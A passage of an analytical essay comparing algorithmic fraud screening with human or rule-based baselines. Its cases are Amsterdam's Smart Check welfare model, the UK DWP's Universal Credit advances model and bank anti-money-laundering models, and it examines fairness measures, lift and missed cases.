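Three measures applied to the same verdicts on the same people give different results. Non-Dutch applicants fare worse by 29% on the city's measure and by 70% on the false-alarm rate. But Dutch applicants fare worse by 19% on the false discovery rate, because a flag against a Dutch applicant is more likely to be a mistake.

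The measures are linked. Let $p$ be the share of a group's applications that deserve investigation, $r$ the share flagged, $d$ the false discovery rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. The city's measure $s$ is then

$$s = r\,d = (1-p)\,f.$$

Two groups with the same $r$ and the same $d$ have the same $s$. But if $p$ differs between them, $f$ must differ too, unless there are no false alarms. An imperfect model therefore cannot have equal results for both groups on every measure when one group's applications contain more problems than the other's.

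A more accurate model can narrow the gaps on every measure at once, even if it cannot close every gap completely, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in arguing that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. Suppose the model had caught 90 more real cases per 1,000 Dutch applicants and wrongly flagged 27 fewer people per 1,000 non-Dutch applicants. The gaps in all three measures would have narrowed, and so would the gap in how often each group was flagged.

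The figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in the sample deserved investigation, so the sample looks very different from ordinary applications. If the real shares were 3% and 6%, $1-p$ would be 0.97 and 0.94, and the city's measure would be almost the same as the false-alarm rate. In live use, choosing between these two measures would then have mattered little, but choosing the false discovery rate instead would still have mattered a great deal.

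All these measures assume that the labels are right. If investigators were too quick to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, some of the 353 correct flags per 1,000 were really false alarms, and the model was more biased than the table shows. Amsterdam had reason to doubt its labels. According to the handbook, designers should ask whether they trust the labels before they choose an error measure, and look for other methods if they don't.

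### Reweighting the training data

The Smart Check team expected the city to cancel the project unless they could correct the bias. They tried reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. In the standard version, which Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, examine, each case gets the weight

$$w = \frac{P(\text{group}) \times P(\text{label})}{P(\text{group and label})}.$$

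The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. For example, 1,000 past investigations might include 600 of Western nationals and 400 of non-Western nationals.

| | Cases | Cases if group and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 260 | 300 | 1.15 |
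| Western, not worth investigating | 340 | 300 | 0.88 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 200 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 200 | 1.25 |

After weighting, half of each group counts as worth investigating, so treating nationality as a warning sign would not improve the model's predictions on the weighted data. The numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

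For a simple model that includes nationality as an input, reweighting amounts to setting a different threshold for each group. In the example, a non-Western applicant would need a score of about 0.66 under the original model to be flagged, and a Western applicant only about 0.49. Reweighting therefore reduces false alarms among non-Western applicants partly by increasing them among Western applicants.

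It seemed to work. In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and the model looked substantially fairer than the caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center reports that the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal testing. Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as a sign that the project could continue.

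The city then published its conclusions in the Algorithm Register, a public list of algorithms used by Dutch government bodies. In the entry, the city says that the model is better than staff at judging which applications to investigate, and that it treats groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city wrote this before the pilot had produced any results. As of its last edit in September 2025, the entry listed the model as "out of use" but still contained both claims in the present tense.

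The published figures for the original model give a reason to doubt the first claim. They imply that it classified 60% of Dutch applicants and 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly. Flagging no Dutch applicants would have been correct for 53% of them, and flagging every non-Dutch applicant would have been correct for 60%. Reweighting may have changed these numbers, but in simulations by Ionescu and colleagues it barely changed overall accuracy.

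### The bias changes direction

In the summer of 2023 the city used the reweighted model to screen all incoming applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The pilot ran from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports, and from April to July according to the register. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications.

| | Nationality group wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
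|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

Both biases had reversed. Applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged, which the city had not checked for. Investigations increased, although the project was supposed to reduce them, and the chance of finding an application worth investigating barely changed from the old process.

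Nobody has established why the bias reversed. Ionescu and colleagues describe one way it can happen. They ran 3,000 rounds of simulations with two invented groups. In most of the simulated datasets, the outcome the models had to predict was more common in one group than in the other. They then compared how often several types of model missed cases in each group. When the group with the more common outcome was a minority, one type, a decision tree, had almost no gap in miss rates before reweighting. Reweighting created a gap of 4.3 percentage points in the opposite direction. The correction in Amsterdam could likewise have been too large if the people who applied in 2023 differed less by nationality than those in the training data.

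Leaving out nationality may have made the effect of reweighting harder to predict. Reweighting could work only through inputs related to nationality, perhaps the number of addresses or a history of benefits. Changing how much those inputs count also changes the scores of everyone else who shares them. This may be why parents, who were already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants, fared even worse after reweighting. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned before the pilot that the method would not guarantee fairness to people who belong to several groups, such as migrant women.

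Measured bias can also vary a lot with the choice of test cases. Open Research Amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* describes an earlier model whose average bias on one measure fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when city data scientists mixed old and new cases before splitting them into training and test sets. A live system can't benefit from this mixing because all of its cases are new.

Some of the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 100 of them. A 22% gap would mean about 45 men and 55 women, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about three times in ten. The gap would be statistically significant only if the model had wrongly flagged more than 300 people, about a fifth of all applicants. The reversal on nationality is harder to dismiss as chance, since Lighthouse Reports describes that gap as substantial.

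### Too many flags

The rise in investigations is easier to explain. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, as one would expect from a model trained on data where half the cases deserved investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold.

The result may also be less damning than it sounds, because a model that flags more people than caseworkers at the same precision may be better at ranking applications. Precision normally falls as a screener flags more people, since the extra applications are less suspicious. Suppose caseworkers would have flagged 112 of the 1,600 applications, or 7%, and been right about 45% of them. They would have found 50 real cases and wrongly flagged 62 people. If the model flagged 200 applications and was also right about 45%, it found 90 real cases and wrongly flagged 110 people. With a higher threshold, the model might have beaten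 caseworkers on precision too.

This reading assumes that the "likelihood" that barely changed was the precision of the flags. If it was the share of all real cases found, the extra investigations found almost no additional cases. Either way, the model failed the city's own test as it was run, because it increased the number of people investigated.

### Losing the baseline

The city could not tell whether the pilot had made the process more or less fair, because Smart Check had completely replaced the caseworkers' first screening. Smart Check wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, but caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women more often. The model was an improvement if caseworkers screening the same applicants would have wrongly flagged women 40% more often than men, but it made things worse if that figure would have been 10%.

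Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which seems to contradict this. The register may explain the discrepancy. An employee checked each application the model had flagged, and staff handling the rest could still refer one for investigation. These people already knew whether the model had flagged an application, so their decisions don't show what caseworkers would have flagged on their own.

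The city still had records of how caseworkers performed in earlier years, and the finding that the model was no better at identifying suspect applications presumably relies on them. But the applicants or the investigators' standards may have changed since then, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate such changes from the effect of the model.

Shadow running would have avoided the problem. Caseworkers could have gone on screening applications while Smart Check scored the same ones with its results hidden. Investigators could then have examined every application that either had flagged, without knowing which had flagged it, plus a random sample of the rest. This would have given the city a paired comparison, and the random sample would have revealed problems that both had missed. (The British government used random checks as the baseline for one of its benefits models.) It would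 have required some extra investigations, which the city could have carried out without consequences for applicants, as it had done in 2022.

To test the model in real use, the city could have assigned half of the applications to caseworkers at random. *Better Together* (2025) used a similar design in American child protection to test the effect of giving workers an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a child would be taken into foster care. Decisions made with the score halved disparities in harm to children by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. The researchers could attribute this to the score because they compared these decisions with ones made without it. With only 1,600 applications, a split trial in Amsterdam would have had to run for longer than a summer to detect any but large differences.

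### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the council he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city abandoned the project altogether in autumn 2024. It estimates Smart Check cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

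De Koning and some of his colleagues had wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, though they accepted that they could not "definitely" say it did not discriminate. The caseworkers could not have met that standard either, since the city's own analysis had found them biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, finds the outcome difficult because stopping was also a decision to return to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI should be held to a higher standard than people when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

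Berkers and Chen are right that the city treated the model and the caseworkers unequally, which is the kind of mistake Demsetz criticised. Stopping the pilot was still reasonable, because the city had no good evidence that Smart Check was better than caseworkers, and the evidence it did have suggested that the model would lead to more investigations. The city has a much weaker defence for doing so little about the caseworkers afterwards, since the measurements that justified correcting the model also showed that the caseworkers' work needed attention. Bodaar has given up on using AI to evaluate applicants and says the city is still working out what it learned.

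Some critics would have opposed Smart Check even if it had beaten the caseworkers on every measure. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to remove age and some other inputs. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications are fraudulent. In its account on Open Research Amsterdam, the city mentions the council's "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm.

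The 3% figure is a weaker objection than it seems, because Smart Check looked for mistakes of all kinds as well as fraud, and caseworkers already screen every application. Error rates can't settle the argument about rights. De Zwart doubts that a government may legitimately use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, and thinks the system had faults that no technical change could fix. Henk Kroon, who helps benefit recipients at the Amsterdam Welfare Association, worries that officials could hide behind an algorithm, making its mistakes harder to correct. A longer trial could have tested Kroon's prediction by comparing how quickly people got wrong decisions reversed with and without the algorithm.

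Some critics object to both the model and the caseworkers, and comparing the two doesn't address their objections either. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, agrees that the existing system discriminates and says the council has always said so. She would have preferred the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its distrust of people on benefits. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, recalls a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

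De Zwart asks why the city doesn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied. In the handbook's terms, that system would help people instead of punishing them. Its designers would worry most about the people it missed, since a false alarm might only result in an unnecessary letter.

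## Benefit advances in Britain: an algorithm against random checks

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has staff check a random sample of cases alongside the ones its model picks out, so the two can be compared. Amsterdam had no such comparison after it replaced its caseworkers' screening. DWP's model screens requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with little or no income. New claimants who can't pay their bills before their first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

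### From interviews to a model

Advances attract fraud because a claimant can invent their circumstances, collect the money and disappear. By the end of 2019 DWP had identified 97,780 suspected cases, worth between £98 million and £147 million. Yet according to DWP's data protection assessment of the model, every advance before the pandemic required a face-to-face meeting with a caseworker. Unless the meetings caught most of these cases, they missed a lot of fraud or didn't always happen before DWP paid. Fraud rose again when the pandemic stopped the meetings.

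DWP has used the model since May 2022. It was trained on older claims that fraud investigators had judged, and it scores each new request for fraud risk. If the score is above a threshold, DWP pauses the payment until a caseworker reviews the evidence and decides whether to pay. Someone whose request is refused can make another one, and their main claim continues separately.

The caseworker doesn't see the score and doesn't know that a model sent the request. DWP also mixes in some requests that the model rated low risk. A caseworker who knew that software had flagged a request might look harder for a reason to refuse it, which would make the model seem more accurate than it is. Amsterdam's pilot lacked this protection, because staff knew which applications Smart Check had flagged.

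### What "three times as effective" means

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering the year to March 2025, reports that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a random sample at identifying fraudulent requests. This ratio is called the lift. It is the share of flagged requests that turn out to be fraudulent, divided by the share of randomly chosen requests that do:

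$$\text{lift} = \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{base rate}}, \qquad \text{share of fraud found} = \text{lift} \times \text{share of requests flagged}.$$

Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 requests are fraudulent, and a model with a lift of 3 flags 5% of them. Staff who checked 5,000 requests at random would find about 100 frauds. The model's 5,000 flags include 300, or 15% of all the fraud. The model still misses the other 1,700, a miss rate of 85%, and 4,700 of the people it flags have done nothing wrong. With the same lift, a model would find only 3% of the fraud if it flagged 1% of requests, and all of it if it flagged a third.

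DWP says that its random sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This presumably means that DWP took the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests. It can't mean that half the sample was high-risk, because then the lift could not exceed 2, even if the low-risk half contained no fraud.

In its December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP withheld how widely it uses the model, citing an exemption for information that could hinder crime prevention. But the fairness assessment limits how large the share of flagged requests could be. The model was 49.24 times as likely to flag people aged 66 and over as people aged 35 to 44, so even if it flagged everyone in the older group, it flagged at most 1/49.24, or about 2%, of the younger one. The ratios for the other age groups, and the fact that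 35 to 44 was the largest group, limit the overall share to about 4%. At a lift of 2.9, the model found at most about 12% of the fraud that staff would recognise.

The number of honest people the model stopped is harder to estimate. Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, wrote to Parliament's spending watchdog that staff refused about 7,000 flagged requests over three years, or roughly 2,300 a year (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). If the model screens 1.4 million requests a year with a steady lift of 2.9, the number of honest people it stops depends on how many requests in the random sample staff refuse.

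| Refused in the random sample | Refused among flagged requests | Flagged per year | Flagged, then approved | Share of fraud found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.8% | 40,000 | 38,000 | 8% |
| 5% | 14.5% | 16,000 | 14,000 | 3% |
| 10% | 29% | 8,000 | 6,000 | 2% |

The model in the top row stops over six times as many honest applicants as the one in the bottom row, though both have the same lift. The fairness assessment gives only the ratio, but DWP must know which row is closest to the truth, since it needed the refusal rate in the random sample to calculate the 2.9.

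### Better than chance, but better than what else?

Random selection is easy to beat. A lift of 2.9 over it doesn't show that the model picks cases better than a fixed rule would, or better than an experienced caseworker who passes on whatever looks odd. A DWP spokesperson quoted in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) described the model as "three times better at identifying fraud risk" without saying that the comparison was with random selection.

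Lift also doesn't help compare the model with the old face-to-face meetings, because a process that checks everybody always has a lift of 1. If caseworkers in those meetings caught 40% of fraudsters, they stopped far more fraud than a model that finds at most 12%. The model's advantage is that it spares most applicants and caseworkers the meeting. DWP makes a similar argument, but it considers only two alternatives to the model, doing nothing or demanding evidence from every applicant. It describes its other fraud controls as complementary to the model.

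DWP could compare the model with other methods without checking any more people. Staff decide every request in the random sample, regardless of whether a selection method would have flagged it, so analysts can test other methods on the sample afterwards. Suppose it contains 10,000 requests, 200 of them fraudulent, and the model would have flagged 400, including 23 frauds. If an older rule would have flagged a different 400, including 40 frauds, the rule has a lift of 5 and is the better way to choose which requests to check.

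Another DWP programme shows that a selection method can appear to do worse than chance. In Targeted Case Review, staff check existing Universal Credit claims, most of them selected by rules as likely to be wrong. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, compared with 24% in the random sample behind DWP's annual fraud statistics, a lift of 0.83. DWP replies that the random exercise counts any error of 10p or more, while reviewers look for expensive ones. This is reasonable, because a rule that finds fewer but larger errors can still save more money. The programme had saved an estimated £581 million by March 2025, at a cost of about £358 million. DWP could test its explanation by comparing the money saved per targeted review with the money saved per random one. The advances model's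 lift has the same limitation, because it is based on the number of requests and not their value.

### When staff are wrong in both groups

DWP counts a request as fraudulent if a caseworker refuses it, so caseworkers' mistakes affect both halves of the ratio. If staff overlook half of the fraud in both flagged and random requests, both shares halve and the lift stays the same. But wrongful refusals can change the lift even when they are equally common in both groups. Suppose 6% of flagged requests and 2% of random ones are fraudulent, a true lift of 3, and staff refuse all of these plus 1% of the honest requests in each group. The measured shares become 6.9% and 3.0%, and the lift drops to 2.3.

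A blind spot shared by the model and the staff has the opposite effect. Suppose 2% of requests involve a familiar kind of fraud and another 2% involve a kind that nobody at DWP recognises. The model flags the familiar kind at three times the rate expected by chance, but does no better than chance on the other. Staff recognise only the familiar kind, so they measure a lift of 3. The true share of fraud is 8% among flagged requests and 4% overall, so the true lift is only 2. DWP could have this problem because the model learned from investigators' past verdicts, and DWP feeds caseworkers' decisions back into it. Hiding the score from caseworkers doesn't solve this, because they can still miss the same kinds of fraud as the model.

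### Who gets stopped

The fairness assessment compares groups on how often the model flagged their requests and how often staff then refused the flagged ones. The last column is the product of the two ratios and shows how often a group's requests were both flagged and refused.

| Group | Compared with | Flagged | Refused once flagged | Flagged and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
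| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No illness reported | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The case against the model is clearest for people over 45, because it flagged them more often than people aged 35 to 44 and its flags were less often right. The figure of 49 for people over 65 describes only 0.1% of the requests, since people that age can normally get Universal Credit only through a partner or by transferring from an older benefit. The result for ages 55 to 65 probably matters more, because that group is much larger.

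Whether the model is unfair to non-UK nationals depends on the measure, as it did in Amsterdam. Flags against them were about as reliable as flags against UK nationals. But the model was more than twice as likely to stop a request that staff then approved if it came from a non-UK national. The National Audit Office concluded that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals for review too often.

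DWP tests whether the two ratios point in the same direction, which doesn't detect a problem with couples. The model flagged couples slightly less often than single claimants, and staff refused couples' flagged requests much less often, so DWP calls the result "good". But a flag against a couple was only a quarter as likely to be right as one against a single claimant. If less accurate flags count against the model for people aged 55 to 65, they should count against it for couples too.

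These groups are based on what applicants told DWP, and fraudsters give false details. Somebody who invents a 60-year-old claimant is counted as a 60-year-old, so a high fraud rate in that age group doesn't mean that real people of that age cheat more. Honest applicants may face extra checks because they resemble the claimants fraudsters often invent.

British equality law protects nine characteristics, but DWP could test only age. It could not test sex, race, disability, sexual orientation, religion or belief, pregnancy and maternity, gender reassignment, or marriage and civil partnership, because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. DWP requires usable answers from at least 70% of a group before it analyses them. It also could not test combinations such as older women. DWP could survey a sample of flagged applicants after deciding their cases, when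 they have less reason to fear that an answer will count against them. Amnesty International was therefore too pessimistic when it said, in evidence quoted by Trendall, that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

### Savings, delays and objections

The National Audit Office puts the model's savings at £4.4 million over three years, or about £630 for each refused request. DWP can't say what the model cost because it doesn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis. DWP also says the model "contributed to" more than halving fraud on advances. The contribution can't have been large. DWP's estimate of this fraud had already fallen to between £20 million and £85 million a year by 2021–22, before the model came into use, and was between zero and £60 million in 2024–25. The model saves about £1.5 million a year, and Schofield credits the department's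 controls as a whole with preventing much more.

In 2025 DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it to reduce the gaps by age and nationality. It argued that a person makes every decision, that the model does better than random selection and that targeted checks spare most applicants. It also found that flagged requests that staff approved were delayed by a median of one day. Some waits could still have been very long, though, and the median excludes anyone whose request staff wrongly refused. Flagged applicants may also have to find extra evidence, a burden that falls most heavily on the groups the model flags too often.

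Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. This is a stronger objection than the miss rate alone, because DWP had defended the model by citing the scale of fraud. The Public Accounts Committee, the spending watchdog to which Schofield wrote, has repeatedly warned that such models could delay or reduce legitimate claims. In January 2025 it said it was still concerned about vulnerable claimants and asked DWP to share its fairness results. DWP briefed the committee privately in June and published the new assessment in July. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained under freedom of information law, had found disparities by age, disability, marital status and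 nationality.

DWP followed up with an assessment of the model's effectiveness, discussed in its *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), which the committee published in September. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, closed its own inquiry in August. Its *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that DWP had shown the IMA, partly through classified information, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. That rules out one cause of the gap but does not close the gap, as Amsterdam found after leaving nationality out of Smart Check.

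In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation and what the results were for each protected group. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures for any group and said that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The advances model sends requests to caseworkers for review, which DWP presumably doesn't count as an investigation.

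### Finding fraud that nobody was looking for

A model trained on known fraud tends to find more of the same. If it can't distinguish a new scheme from ordinary claims, it won't flag the scheme, and the precision of its flags may stay high while losses grow. Random checks can catch the new scheme if the caseworker can recognise it on close inspection, because they don't depend on assumptions about what fraud looks like. Targeted Case Review includes some randomly chosen claims for this reason.

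Random checks also show how much the model misses. In the example with 100,000 requests, the 95,000 that the model didn't flag contain 1,700 frauds. A random check of 1,000 of them would find about 18, which would put the number missed between roughly 1,000 and 2,700. Checking 10,000 would narrow that to between about 1,450 and 1,950, but would put nearly 10,000 honest people through a review. This burden may be why DWP's sample has not produced an official fraud rate. Schofield says that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the exact proportion of fraudulent requests, and that it infers the level of fraud from wider statistics.

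A small random sample is still useful if DWP keeps it running, because results accumulate from month to month and a sudden rise in refusals would be a warning. DWP can also use the random cases to retrain the model, along with the requests the model already flags as suspicious. A baseline that relies on human reviewers is harder to preserve, because reviewers leave or lose practice once software takes over their work.

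DWP is now testing an AI model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making the decisions, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. Here the model can be compared with an existing method, the rules that already choose most cases for Targeted Case Review. DWP could run the blind paired comparison that Amsterdam never ran and include some randomly chosen claims. The trial would show whether the model beats both the rules and random selection, and could measure the result in pounds.

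## Bank monitoring for fraud and money laundering: learned models against fixed rules

Most banks already use fixed rules to look for money laundering, so they can compare a model with those rules, as DWP could in Targeted Case Review. The law requires banks to watch for payments that may disguise the source of criminal money, and to report suspicious ones to the authorities. A rule raises an alert whenever a payment meets a set condition, and an analyst then decides whether to pursue it.

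*Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (2018) gives the example of an American bank that pays a company in India to flag every transaction above $10,000. The company also flags amounts just below that limit, such as $9,999, and series of payments that add up to it, such as five of $2,000 within 24 hours. An analyst reviews each flag and decides whether to send it to the bank's headquarters.

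Most alerts do not lead to a report to the authorities. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) reports that rule-based systems often had "false positive rates exceeding 95%". This must mean the share of alerts that are wrong, because a bank whose rules flagged 95% of harmless payments would have to investigate almost everything. The figure is plausible. *Detecting money laundering transactions with machine learning* (Jullum, Løland and colleagues, 2020) examined 2,557 alerts from Norway's largest bank, and only 147 of them (6%) led to a report.

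### How a model ranks customers

Rules tend to check one sign at a time. Suppose a bank flags any payment above $10,000 and anyone who pays more than ten new people in a week. Someone who opened an account last month, receives $9,000 and sends it to nine new people within the hour triggers neither rule. A learned model can combine signs that are weak on their own. It scores every customer or payment, and analysts review the highest scores first until they run out of time.

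The Singaporean bank OCBC built a model of this kind to find money mules, whose accounts receive stolen money and quickly pass it on. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before. It uses 280 inputs, such as the ratio of money coming in to money going out and how the past week compares with the past 180 days. The bank trained it on 1,680 known mules, whom police or the bank's analysts had identified, and 496 customers whom analysts had cleared. The bank then added customers whom nobody had investigated, treating them as innocent, until there were five innocent customers for every mule, which implies it added about 7,900.

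### OCBC's comparison

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the model's first month in live use with the rules it replaced. The numbers of confirmed mules and false alarms can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per month | 211 | 302 |
| Share confirmed as mules | 61% | 89% |
| Confirmed mules | about 129 | about 269 |
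| False alarms | about 82 | about 33 |

The model found more than twice as many money mules as the rules did and raised fewer than half as many false alarms. It was more precise even though it raised more alerts, which is good evidence that it ranks customers better than they did. The gap is far too large to be due to chance.

The bank measured all of this itself. Every author works for OCBC, and its own team of three analysts decided which alerts were right. Before investigating each alert, the analysts read a short account, written by a language model, of why the customer looked suspicious, which may have influenced their decisions. DWP hides its model's score from caseworkers to avoid this kind of influence. In tests on 20 alerts, the language models also sometimes overstated how much a factor had contributed to the score, occasionally tenfold. Still, the model's precision would fall to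 the rules' 61% only if these accounts were responsible for nearly a third of the confirmations, which seems unlikely.

A bigger problem for other banks is that OCBC's rules were unusually good. Their precision was about ten times that of the Norwegian alerts, perhaps because OCBC was looking only for mules and its rules already drew on customers' profiles and contacts as well as their payments. A bank with worse rules has more to gain from a model, but it can't assume its model would reach 89%.

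Zhang and colleagues also report "60% incremental adverse detection beyond existing review workflows", a figure they don't define. It can't be the rise in confirmed mules, because that was 109%. If it means that 60% of the mules the model found were new to the bank, other checks had already found the remaining 108 or so, and the real gain was smaller than the table suggests.

### The mules that nobody finds

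None of these figures measures how many mules go undetected. The paper reports that the model catches 82% of mules, but that figure covers only cases that somebody had reviewed. Each week the model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts have time to review about 100. If they confirm 89 mules in a week with 25,000 cases, and one in 500 of the 24,900 unreviewed cases is also a mule, they miss about 50. The model and analysts together would then catch only 64% of that week's mules.

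The Norwegian study has the same problem, more severely. Jullum and colleagues found that their model could have picked out 95% of the reported transactions with 36% fewer checks than the existing system, or 80% with 51% fewer. But every reported transaction had first set off one of the bank's rules, so the rules automatically had a perfect catch rate. Any payment that the model scored highly but the rules had not flagged was counted as a mistake, although nobody had investigated it.

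Some systems can't reduce misses, because they only sort the alerts that rules have already raised. *Anti-Money Laundering Alert Optimization Using Machine Learning with Graphs* (2021) describes one that removed 80% of false alarms and kept over 90% of the true ones. This could save analysts a lot of time, but the bank would still miss every case the rules missed, plus up to 10% of the cases they caught.

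Even the verdicts on flagged cases are uncertain. According to *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022), banks generally receive little feedback on the reports they file. A "confirmed" case is usually one that an analyst found suspicious, and the bank may never learn whether the customer was laundering money. OCBC's training data included police orders to seize funds, which are more informative because police can find a money mule through a victim's complaint, without the bank's help. Checking how many customers subject to these orders each system had already flagged would give a rough estimate of its misses.

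### Parallel running and sampling below the threshold

A bank can also run the rules and the model side by side for a few months in a blind paired comparison. Suppose the rules find 130 mules, the model finds 270, and both find 100 of the same ones. The bank then knows of 300 mules, including 30 that the model missed.

The overlap also makes it possible to estimate how many mules escaped both systems. The model found 100 of the rules' 130 mules, or 77%. If it found the same share of all the others, the total number of mules is

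$$N \approx \frac{130 \times 270}{100} = 351,$$

and about 50 escaped both. The true number is probably higher, because a mule who behaves enough like an ordinary customer to avoid the rules is also more likely to get past the model.

Another remedy is to check some of the cases that score just below the alert threshold. OCBC raises alerts for scores of 0.8 and above, and it adjusted the scores so that 0.8 should mean an 80% chance that the customer is a mule. If the scores are equally reliable below the threshold, a customer who scores 0.75 is more likely to be a mule than the average customer flagged by the old rules, and it would probably be worth hiring another analyst. But OCBC had verdicts on no more than eight cases in each of the lower score bands, far too few to test this. Checking 100 cases between 0.7 and 0.8 would give a good idea of how reliable the scores are in that range.

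This kind of sampling needs few checks because mules are common near the threshold, but it can't find mules who look like ordinary customers. Suppose 400 unreviewed cases score between 0.6 and 0.8, and 24,000 score lower. If analysts check 50 of the 400 and find 30 mules, there are probably about 240 in that group. If they check 100 of the 24,000 and find none, up to 3% of the larger group, or 720 people, could still be mules. Narrowing that range would take many random checks like DWP's.

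*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (2022) describes a bank that tested a model for scoring alerts from some of its simpler rules. The model automatically closed the lowest-scoring alerts, and a dedicated team rechecked them. These checks could reveal alerts the model had wrongly closed, but not suspicious transactions the rules had never flagged.

### Refused card payments

With card fraud, the mistakes a bank doesn't discover are mostly false alarms. Cardholders usually notice a fraudulent charge and dispute it, so the bank learns about the fraud it missed. But if the bank refuses a genuine purchase, it may not find out unless the customer complains.

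Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* gives American figures from about 2015. Shops lost $118 billion in sales in a year to wrongly refused card payments, which affected around 15% of cardholders, while card fraud came to $9 billion. The ratio of 13 to 1 makes refusals look worse than they are, because a shop that loses a $100 sale loses only its profit on that sale, and the customer may pay another way. The $9 billion is also the wrong comparison, because it leaves out the fraud that refusals prevented.

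Suppose that refusing a genuine $100 purchase costs the shop and customer $10 between them, and that letting a fraudulent one through costs $100. Refusals are then worthwhile if at least one in eleven stops a fraud. A system could be wrong in nine of every ten refusals and still save more than it costs, although $10 is much too low an estimate for somebody stranded at a petrol station.

A model that distinguishes fraud better can catch more of it while refusing fewer genuine purchases. Mastercard said in 2021 that clients using its learned system had 30% fewer wrongful refusals and a 20% higher fraud detection rate, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025). At those rates, a bank that had stopped $100 million of fraud while refusing $900 million of genuine purchases would now stop $120 million and refuse $630 million. That would be an excellent result,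 but Mastercard was describing a product it sells, and the clients' previous systems may have been poor.

Visa's *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric* cites a 2026 industry report in which fraud fell for the second year running while wrongful refusals kept rising. Visa also has products to sell, but the pattern is a useful warning that falling fraud alone is weak evidence of a better system, since any system can reduce fraud by refusing more purchases. A bank could measure its false alarms by approving a small random sample of the low-value purchases it would have refused and counting how many the cardholders dispute.

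### How rules and models fail

Criminals can learn a fixed rule and keep their transactions just within its limits, and a scheme that no rule covers raises no alert. But a bank can state exactly why a rule raised an alert, and it can change a bad rule the same day.

A model tends to miss whatever its training data lacked. If some of the 7,900 uninvestigated customers in OCBC's training data were mules of an undiscovered kind, the model learned to treat accounts like theirs as safe. Retraining may not fix this, because OCBC feeds analysts' verdicts back into the model, but analysts mainly see cases the model selected. Models can also drift, getting worse as criminals and ordinary customers change their habits. One month of live use is too short to show how quickly that happens.

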